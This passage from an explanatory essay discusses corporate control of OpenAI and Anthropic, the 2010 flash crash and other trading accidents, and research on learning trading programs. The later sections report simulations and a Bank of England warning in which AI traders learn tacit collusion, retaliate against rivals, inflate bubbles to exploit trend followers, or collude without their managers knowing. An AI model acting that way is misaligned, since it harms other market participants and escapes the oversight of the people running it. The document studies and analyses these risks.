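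The OpenAI case does meet the test of a power that its holders tried to use and could not. The directors had the legal right to refuse to bring Altman back, but they might have been left with no staff. The winners were identifiable people who wanted the outcome, namely Altman, the staff and the investors. Lew Cirne's investors were able to remove him from Wily because the firm needed their money. OpenAI needed its researchers at least as much, and they used the same kind of leverage to bring a chief executive back.

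In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and said that the nonprofit remained in control (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft ended up with a slightly larger stake than the nonprofit, 27% against 26%, and with access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025).

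California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. As in a charter renewal, the company needed something from the state, and the state set conditions.

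However, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has responded by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. The Foundation itself also has a large financial stake in the company's success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its interest at the end of 2025 at $167 billion and its grants that year at about $41 million. The chief executive or his designee still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

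Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees and the maker of the Claude models, divides control differently. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of share, and three of them matter most for control:

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Election of a majority of the board, four directors out of seven |
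| Class F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| Class A | The public, employees and founders | At most 49.9% of those votes |

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The buyers have hardly any influence. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep 50.1% of the vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their 50.1% follows the public's votes, and it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Wasserman found that founders usually lose control as they raise money, and this structure is designed to prevent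 that.

The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the trust has four directors, but that for one of those seats a board committee can refuse to approve an appointment, or a removal without cause, and put the decision to a vote of the employees. Without the employees' support, the trust can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

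These arrangements protect Anthropic's purpose from its investors much better than from its founders. That may be sensible if investors are the bigger danger, but it depends on the founders' aims staying the same. After they leave, the trust will matter more, and the directors it doesn't choose will be harder to replace quickly, because the board will switch to staggered three-year terms. It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous but profitable model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. No serious dispute has yet tested the arrangement, and OpenAI's looked strong on paper but proved weak the weekend its board relied on it.

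### What worked, and how long it took

| Tool | Where it worked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on rescue money | Regulating Act, 1773 | 8 years after the Company gained Bengal's taxes |
| Direct supervision by the state | Pitt's India Act, 1784 | 19 years |
| Expiry of the charter | Loss of the Indian monopoly in 1813 and of all trade in 1833 | 48 and 68 years |
| Takeover by the state | Government of India Act, 1858 | 93 years |
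| Competition law, enforced in court | Break-up of Standard Oil, 1911 | 21 years after the Sherman Act, 29 after the trust |

Rescue money restrained the Company fastest, because the directors had to accept the terms or go bankrupt. It only works in a crisis, though, because a profitable company doesn't need rescuing. If Bengal's taxes had covered the cost of the Company's wars, North would have had much less to bargain with in 1772.

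When a company's charter expires, legislators can restrain it without waiting for a crisis. In 1813, the East India Company's directors needed a vote in Parliament to keep their monopoly, so opponents could end it by blocking that vote. Most modern companies have charters with no end date, so legislators who want to restrain them must pass something new over the companies' opposition. OpenAI made its bargain with California only because it wanted to change its structure.

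Courts restrained Standard Oil effectively once they had a national law to apply. Ohio's 1892 victory against the company had little effect because Standard Oil could reorganize in New Jersey. Efforts to hold individuals accountable had poor results. In the East India Company's case, Parliament cleared Clive, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings nine years after Burke began his inquiry.

None of these tools undid the harm already done. Refiners whom Rockefeller had driven out of business by the 1880s got nothing from the 1911 judgment. Parliament passed the Regulating Act three years after the worst of the Bengal famine, and Indian taxpayers were still paying dividends to the Company's shareholders a century later.

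## Flash crashes and what caused them

A flash crash is a very fast, large fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes or seconds. The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was mostly over in about half an hour, before any legislature or court could have acted, whereas Parliament took decades to bring the East India Company under control. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 1,000 points, or 9%, on the day, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010), and it rebounded almost as quickly. Because programs did much of the trading and hardly anyone could have wanted the crash, it is a good test of whether trading algorithms can escape human intent.

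### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account of the crash later that year. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago. One E-mini is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so it was worth about $55,000 that day. A seller of E-minis gains when the index falls, so investors who fear a fall can sell E-minis as protection and keep their shares.

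On 6 May, a fund company set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies it as Waddell & Reed, an old-fashioned investment firm in Kansas. The firm used a program that sold 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking. When the firm had made a sale of this size within the previous year, its traders had entered some orders by hand and used programs that did consider price and time. The earlier sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, while the sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

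| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. The market is already volatile and buy orders are getting scarcer. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange pauses trading in the E-mini. |
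| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares trade at normal prices again. |

The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, or units in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Falling prices then triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. Hardly anyone was buying, so some of these orders met stub quotes, offers far from the market price that trading firms had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges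 later cancelled these trades.

### A selling rule that could feed on itself

Large investors often tie their selling to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. But volume can rise without new buyers. If traders start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume jumps to 100,000 a minute, the program sells 9,000 a minute, even though nobody wants to hold more contracts than before.

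This becomes a runaway process only if the program's own sales generate enough trading. If each contract it sells leads to $r$ contracts of trading within a minute, as successive buyers resell it, then selling $S$ contracts adds $rS$ to the volume, and the program sells a further $0.09rS$ in the following minute. As with the fly book's runaway price, growth requires a multiplier greater than 1. Here the multiplier is $0.09r$, so each contract must change hands more than 11 times in a minute.

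Eleven resales a minute would be extraordinary in a calm market, but this market was volatile. The regulators found that in the last 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, which the regulators called "hot potato" volume. Themis Trading, a brokerage whose blog had long criticised high-frequency trading, argued that this volume, not the sale, was the real problem. The regulators reported that high-frequency traders traded 140,000 contracts from 2:41 to 2:44, a third of the total. Themis calculated from these figures that the whole market traded about 424,000 contracts in those four minutes.

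The program's sales do not fit this account well. Nine per cent of 424,000 is about 38,000, more than the program sold in the 13 minutes before the pause. Either it fell behind its target at the busiest moment, or the figure of 140,000 counts some contracts twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller. The sales after the pause fit even less well. While the price was rising, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, or about 7,000 a minute, compared with an average of 2,700 a minute during the fall. Fast selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash, and a good explanation must also cover why so few people were buying at 2:45.

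### Why there were so few buyers

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records that show which account was behind each E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Over 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. Using data from the three days before the crash, the paper identifies intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much. It classifies the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers.

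Together, the intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the fund company was selling 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors buying to keep bought, at least five times as many as the intermediaries were prepared to hold. Other accounts bought most of the excess. They probably included many arbitrageurs, who could buy more E-minis because they were selling shares at the same time.

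High-frequency traders kept trading during the crash. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, but total trading had more than doubled, so they traded more than usual. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. They found that high-frequency traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, then reversed within about ten seconds, both on ordinary days and during the crash. The slower market makers, who normally buy when the price dips, did change their pattern.

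The high-frequency traders still contributed to the fall. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the fall, and the price dropped further. On a normal day, those sales would barely have affected the market, but with so few buy orders left, the traders' usual habit could do damage. This did not require a new and dangerous strategy or a malfunctioning program.

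The records list trades but leave out orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them. Ninety-nine per cent of the buy orders disappeared between the morning and 2:45, and the records cannot show who withdrew them.

Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang that may explain why intermediaries hold so little. In the model, being constantly ready to buy costs money, so market makers prepare only for sales of ordinary size. When a much larger sale arrives, the price has to fall a long way before anyone finds it worthwhile to buy the rest. A crash can then occur even when every trader acts sensibly and there is no bad news about the companies.

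### Other explanations of 2010

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that the conditions for the crash had been building for hours. Intermediaries lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and a long run of orders in one direction is a warning that this is happening. Easley and colleagues divided trading into blocks of equal volume and measured how one-sided each was. If buyers initiated the trades for 3,000 contracts in a block of 10,000 and sellers initiated the other 7,000, the imbalance is 4,000, or 40%. They found abnormal imbalances well before the crash and inferred that intermediaries had good reason to withdraw. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014, finding that the measure peaked only after the crash and tends to rise simply because trading is heavy. Even if Easley and colleagues are right, their account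 better explains why the market was fragile that afternoon than why it crashed at 2:45.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, focus on arbitrageurs, who normally buy E-minis and sell SPY when E-minis become cheaper, so someone selling in Chicago is in effect also selling to buyers in New York. They found that this link failed just before the crash, which left the fund company with only the buyers in Chicago. At the worst point, E-minis cost over 1% less than SPY, although both track the same index. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in which Yueshen summarises the work, estimates that the sale cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million more than it should have, or about $1,300 to $3,100 a contract (2% to 6% of its value). On this account, the company usually blamed for the crash was one of its main victims. Menkveld and Yueshen call their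 evidence suggestive, and it does not establish what broke the link.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, denied that the fund company's program had pushed the price down. It argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, and it blamed delays in the data that exchanges send to traders. But in Menkveld and Yueshen's records, half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at whatever price buyers are offering. Nanex was right, though, that most of the program's selling came after the price reached its low.

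US shares trade on many exchanges, which probably made the flash crash worse. CFA Institute's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* reports that measures of this fragmentation help to explain which securities had the most extreme price moves. Fragmentation cannot explain the E-mini's own fall as directly, because all E-minis trade in one place.

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. CFTC (2015), the regulator's civil complaint, describes a program that placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. On some days these orders made up as much as 40% of all active sell orders. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices. Sarao profited from the swings. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing,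 the crime of placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao certainly manipulated the market, but this does little to explain the crash. According to the complaint, the price typically rebounded when he switched the program off. On 6 May he switched it off about five minutes before the low, and the price kept falling. The program had also run on many other days without a crash. At most, Sarao helped scare buyers away from a market that already had too few.

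Most of these explanations are compatible. The regulators describe a large sale that ignored the price. Kirilenko and colleagues add that intermediaries had little capacity to absorb it, and Menkveld and Yueshen add that the usual way of reaching other buyers had stopped working. How much each factor contributed is still disputed, but all the explanations account for the crash by the rules and incentives traders had that day.

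### Five seconds without trading

The Chicago exchange stopped the E-mini's fall with a rule it had written beforehand. Its computer checks whether a chain of automatic stop orders is about to push the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. If so, it suspends trades for five seconds, while traders can still place, change or cancel orders. The exchange then holds an auction, in which everyone trades at a single price, and normal trading resumes.

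Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, though too short for an investment committee to meet. A buyer who thinks the price is too low may still hesitate while it is falling, because it could be lower a second later. During a pause, buyers can add orders without any of them having to be the first to take the loss, and the auction brings those orders together. This would explain why the price began to rise as soon as trading resumed, even though the fund company was selling faster than before.

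The price might have turned at 2:45 even without the pause, and we can't rule that out from a single case. Share trading offers some further evidence that the pause mattered. The New York Stock Exchange could slow its own trading in a share and bring in a human dealer, but other exchanges carried on trading the same share. Many of the absurd share prices came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Regulators later introduced pauses that cover every exchange at once.

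### Crashes too fast for people to see

Individual shares have much smaller and more frequent crashes. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or over a dozen per trading day. Rises were about as common as falls. The final version was published in 2013 and attracted wide attention.

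Johnson and colleagues noticed that the shortest events seemed different in kind. Large price moves usually follow a power law, under which a move twice as large is rarer by a fixed factor. Events lasting over a second fitted this pattern well, but the pattern no longer fitted well once the researchers included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster takes around 650 milliseconds to see that the king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this limit people no longer take part and the market becomes a purely "machine ecology".

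They explained the change with a model in which each program has a few fixed strategies for responding to the last few price movements and uses whichever has recently done best. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they look at fewer movements and have fewer possible strategies. With three past movements, for instance, the model has 16. A thousand programs would then have to share those 16 strategies, so whole groups of them would buy or sell at the same moment.

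Crowding, in which many programs trade the same way at once, greatly widens the gap between the numbers of buyers and sellers. If 1,000 programs each decide by tossing a coin, the numbers typically differ by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the programs move in ten blocks of 100, with one toss per block, the typical difference is about 316. In a 2013 University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots*, Johnson described such groups as a "cyber mob". Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* suggested that similar swarms of rival programs might one day give rise to an advanced AI, but share prices are no evidence for that. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German news item, reports a warning from Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund that adopting AI could lead traders to herd and cause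 flash crashes.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offered a more mundane explanation the same year. It examined 5,140 of these events, from four especially volatile months, and attributed them to a US rule that protects only the best price on each exchange. For example, a trader might want to sell 10,000 shares at once when exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00. Below that price, B has buyers for 20,000 shares at $49.99, while A has only scattered buyers down to $49.00. An order called an intermarket sweep lets the trader sell 100 shares on B and send the other 9,900 to A. The price on A instantly drops by 2%, and the buyers at $49.99 on B never get a chance to trade.

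Sweep orders started 68% of the events that Golub and colleagues examined. Another 5% came from exchanges forwarding orders automatically under the same rule, and 27% fitted neither pattern. In a typical case in October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 0.4 seconds and then returned to its earlier level. Of the 58 trades involved, 57 were labelled as sweep orders.

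The rule that Golub and colleagues blame could cause rises as well as falls, since a trader can sweep through sell orders as easily as buy orders. It therefore survives Johnson and colleagues' argument that no rule about crashes could be responsible because rises were as common as falls. Golub and colleagues' explanation is also better supported, because they could see the sweep labels on the trades, whereas nobody observed the crowds in Johnson and colleagues' model. It is still incomplete, because the labels show how an order reached the exchange but not why so few people were waiting on the other side or why someone was in such a hurry.

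Later research points mostly to a shortage of buyers and sellers. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) found that 60% of the events it studied from 2007 and 2008 began with a single large order. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 similar events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US shares. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, when small investors were driving up the prices of shares that professionals had bet against, and American Airlines alone had 444.

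Henrichs and colleagues found that the biggest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and that the gap between buying and selling prices was already widening before an event began. Events clustered just after the market opened and just after it closed, when traders cancel many orders. They think it hardly matters whether programs or people are trading, because either can cancel an order or send a large one. They don't rule out other causes. But if a single order can cause an event when the order book is nearly empty, many of these events don't require even two programs reacting to each other.

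### When one firm's mistake is enough

Some accidents have a much simpler cause. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, began using new software. According to the SEC's findings, a technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on a trading function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, customers' orders triggered the old function, which kept sending orders because an earlier change had disabled the part that counted how many shares it had already traded.

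Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old function there too. In 45 minutes Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that a pop-up had shown only the first 18 of its 711 warnings and that the trader could simply dismiss it. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually through the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the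 time the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

Citigroup's error resembled the 2010 crash because in both cases a program kept selling, as instructed, into a market with too few buyers. The fund company had sold about $1.9 billion of E-minis when the exchange paused trading in 2010, an amount similar to Citigroup's sales. Citigroup sold on a British public holiday, when fewer people were trading. Unlike Citigroup, which had made a mistake, the fund company meant to sell. Knight's accident depended much less on other traders, because its programs would have kept sending orders whatever the rest of the market did.

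### Escape for minutes, and the missing role of selection

| Event | Unplanned? | Unwanted? | Uncorrectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US markets, May 2010 | Yes | Yes, except by a few lucky buyers | For minutes, until the pause and the cancelled trades |
| Subsecond events | Often, though a trader who sweeps an exchange accepts the risk of a bad price | Often | While they last, but regulators can change the rules behind them |
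| Knight, 2012 | Yes | Yes | For 45 minutes, because staff did not find the cause |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No, the trader cancelled the order |

People were too slow to correct a subsecond crash while it was happening, but they can still act before and afterwards. When the exchange company BATS first sold its own shares to the public in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent in a second and a half, as Golub and colleagues describe. BATS withdrew the shares the same day. None of the four cases left a program's owner or an exchange with less power than before, so none amounts to disempowerment.

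Selection played no direct part in these crashes. No strategy had time to multiply or die out in the 13 minutes before the 2010 trading pause. Johnson describes an "ecology" of trading programs, but in the model the programs only switch between strategies they already have. They never fail, and nothing copies the successful ones.

Selection might still have shaped the market in the years before the crash. High-frequency traders who held large positions may have gone bankrupt in earlier falls, leaving mostly firms that hold almost nothing and sell quickly. If so, competition would have removed the traders who could have absorbed a big sale. This is plausible because selection among such firms can be fast. But Huang and Wang's model predicts the same small holdings from deliberate choice, and four days of records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require knowing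 whether new firms started with small limits on their holdings or whether firms with large limits went out of business.

The clearest case of selection came after an accident and worked against the behaviour that had caused it. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival, Getco, the following year. Its failure gave every other trading firm a strong reason to check how it installed its own software. The fund company, by contrast, survived, though its sale may have cost it over $200 million more than necessary.

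People also disagree about whether traders or the market should adapt. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed trading algorithms for turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices. Chauhan wanted traders to retrain their programs instead of asking the regulator to redesign the auction. As the head of an exchange, Chauhan has an obvious interest in that answer. But people control both remedies, and in 2010, too, a different selling rule in Kansas or an earlier pause in New York might have prevented most of the damage.

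## Trading programs that learn to collude or destabilise markets

The trading programs in the 2010 crash followed rules that people had written, so investigators could trace the selling to a particular instruction. Programs that learn to trade are harder to explain this way because nobody wrote their strategies. Those strategies come from training, as Prediction Company's did, or from reasoning about the market as the programs trade. In simulations, such programs have held back from competing with each other, inflated bubbles and rushed to withdraw money from healthy funds.

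### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each cell contains a Q-value, which estimates how much that action will earn in that situation, including the later profits it leads to. The program then repeats four steps, often many millions of times:

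1. Find the row for the current situation.
2. Choose the action with the highest Q-value or, some of the time, a random action.
3. Record the profit or loss and the new situation that follows.
4. Update the Q-value of the action just taken.

The update uses this rule:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',x')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $x$ the action, $\pi$ the profit and $s'$ the new situation. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value in the new situation's row. The discount factor, $\rho$, makes later profits count for slightly less than immediate ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the latest result gets.

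For example, buying 10 shares after a calm day might have a Q-value of 100. The program buys them, earns 8, and reaches a situation where the best action has a Q-value of 110. If $\rho$ is 0.95, the latest result is worth 8 + 0.95 × 110 = 112.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the program moves the Q-value a tenth of the way towards that figure, from 100 to 101.25.

Because the rule includes the value of the next situation, a program can learn to give up some profit now if this reliably leads to better situations later. It can learn this without representing why it works, or even that it has competitors.

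The random choices matter because the program only learns about actions it tries. Designers usually start training with almost entirely random actions and gradually reduce the randomness. Once little randomness is left, an action that looks bad may never be tried again, even if its poor results were due to chance.

### Collusion without communication

Research on collusion by learning programs usually starts from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. They had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without ever communicating. Each could react to the previous period's prices, and if one cut its price, the other cut its own too, which made undercutting unprofitable.

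Collusion should be harder in a financial market, where traders cannot see who placed which order. They see a price, which also moves when other people trade. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs could manage it anyway. In their simulated market, two programs trade a new asset each period and know what it will be worth at the end of the period. A hedge fund with good research might be in this position with an option that expires the same day. There are three other kinds of participant:

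- Noise traders place random orders.
- Habitual investors ignore news and simply buy more as the price falls below the asset's usual value.
- A market maker sets the price, trying to price the asset accurately while holding as little of it as possible.

Each program takes as input the current asset's value and the previous asset's price and value. These inputs have 3,100 possible combinations, each with 15 order sizes to choose from, so the table has 46,500 cells.

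Informed traders compete by trading heavily and collude by holding back. Imagine that an asset is worth $12 more than its price and that each unit the two traders buy raises the price by $1:

| Units bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each (competition) | $8 | $16 each |
| 3 each (perfect cartel) | $6 | $18 each |
| 4.5 and 3 (one trader cheats) | $7.50 | $20.25 for the cheat, $13.50 for the other |

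Both traders do better in the cartel than in competition, but each has an incentive to cheat. The programs in the simulations overcame this incentive in two ways.

The first works when there are many habitual investors and little random trading. The previous price then reveals how heavily the programs traded. If it moved only moderately towards the asset's true value, both programs must have held back, and they learn to hold back again. If it moved a long way, they learn to trade heavily in the next period. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984 as a way for firms to sustain a cartel.

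In these conditions the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level, and this extra profit was roughly three-quarters of what a perfect cartel would make. Dou and colleagues then forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both programs traded heavily and earned less than usual. This retaliation was much weaker a period later. When Dou and colleagues stopped giving the programs the previous price, the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the programs had been using that price to retaliate against heavier trading and so deter it.

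Nobody had written retaliation into the programs. Early in training, when both act mostly at random, heavy trading earns the most. Once both trade heavily all the time, heavy trading earns much less and its Q-values fall. Through occasional random choices, the programs then learn that trading less earns more after a moderate price move. As both do this more often, moderate price moves become more common, which reinforces the behaviour.

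With more random trading or few habitual investors, the previous price reveals too little for this to work. The programs still made extra profit, but because both made the same mistake. Sometimes a program buys heavily just as noise traders happen to be buying. It overpays, loses a lot, and lowers its Q-value for heavy buying so far that it stops trying it. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the Q-value becomes too high, but the program keeps buying heavily and ordinary results soon correct it. Heavy trading has the most variable results, so both programs abandon it too readily and end up trading cautiously.

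Longer training does not fully fix this, because a fixed $\alpha$ always gives recent results some weight. Dou and colleagues mostly used $\alpha$ = 0.01. At that value, ignoring later profits, the random error in a Q-value settles at about 7% of the standard deviation of a single result. In a noisy market, that can be larger than the difference between a good action and a bad one. Consistent with this, they found in an earlier version of the paper that profits from this shared mistake rose with $\alpha$, which they call the "forgetting rate".

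When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade heavily in the noisy market, it earned more and the other program did not react, but the first program then went back to trading cautiously. The researchers call this kind of collusion "artificial stupidity", and the kind that arises in the market with little noise "artificial intelligence". Both weaken as more programs compete, and both make prices less accurate and reduce liquidity. In the market with little noise, the programs' profits came almost entirely from the habitual investors.

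Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues rule out in their first paragraph. The objection is fair for the second route, in which each program makes an error that happens to benefit both, and Dou and colleagues concede that Calvano's definition might exclude this route too. The first route is much closer to what cartels do, because the programs hold back only as long as heavy trading brings retaliation. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour because competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, and so hardly covers either route.

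### Speculators that exploit trend followers

The programs in those experiments react to the last price but do not plan. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes newer simulations, done with Dou and Ji, in which programs plan ahead and learn to steer prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes the kind of market involved, which has trend followers, arbitrageurs with limited money, and a few well-informed speculators.

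For example, the speculators might buy a $100 share at the same time, paying $102 on average and pushing its price to $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $110. The speculators then sell together at an average of $107, making $5 a share, and the trend followers are left with shares that fall back towards $100. Arbitrageurs would normally stop this by selling as soon as the price passed $100, but they don't have enough money. In the simulations, the speculators learned to create such bubbles and coordinate their selling, which caused crash-like reversals and made prices more volatile.

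In the simulated market with three strategies, trend followers also made prices swing more, but no other trader set out to exploit them, as the planning programs do. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this exploitation as manipulation. Human traders have long done similar things on purpose, but a learning program could arrive at manipulation by pursuing profit, without its owner intending or noticing it.

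The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) had warned that advanced trading models might learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit, and then act to make stress more likely. It added that they might collude without their human managers knowing. The Bank presented these as possibilities. The simulations of planning programs are the nearest thing to a demonstration, but they depend on a large supply of trend followers to exploit. In a real market, trend followers who kept losing money this way would have less to invest, so the programs would have less to exploit unless new trend followers arrived.

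### Investors that learn to run

Learning from bad luck can also hurt the programs that do it. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put AI investors in a simplified run on a mutual fund. Each investor either keeps its shares or redeems them for cash. If the fund's investments are very weak, it fails whatever the investors do. If the investments are strong enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. In between, it survives only if enough investors stay, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

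The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fund could have survived all of them leaving. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Staying invested usually pays more but may pay nothing, while redeeming pays a small, certain amount.

Suppose staying invested pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.35, while redeeming always pays 1. A program with an accurate estimate of 1.35 and an $\alpha$ of 0.3 lowers that estimate to 0.945 after a single failure, which is less than the payoff from redeeming. If the program has stopped making random choices, it never stays invested again, so it never receives the payoffs that would correct its estimate.

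This is nearly the same flaw as the one behind "artificial stupidity". It increases the programs' profits at other people's expense in the trading simulations, but costs them money in the fund. Because the flaw's effect depends on the market, the extra profits in the noisy trading simulations are poor evidence that the programs are good at making money.

Anand and colleagues also tested large language models, which decide by reasoning about a written description of the fund. These models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund was of middling strength, some redeemed and others stayed, even though the models were identical and had the same instructions. Their written reasoning showed that some predicted the others would stay, while some predicted they would leave. Economic theory allows either outcome here, and the instructions gave no reason to prefer one. When each model instead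 received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their predictions became more alike and they acted together. The same change made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that language models were the safer choice for financial stability, and that the choice of AI is a new kind of risk. The result probably depends on how the models learn as well as their type. These language models had no past losses to learn from, and retraining them on a firm's own trading results might give them the same bias against staying invested.

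Language models that agree with each other are not necessarily dangerous either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with one asset and gradually replaced noise traders with language models, including two of Anthropic's. As the number of language models grew, the price stayed closer to the asset's fair value, because their estimates of that value were all roughly right and their trades pushed the price back when it strayed. This benefit depends on their shared information being accurate.

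### AI agents that manage clients' portfolios

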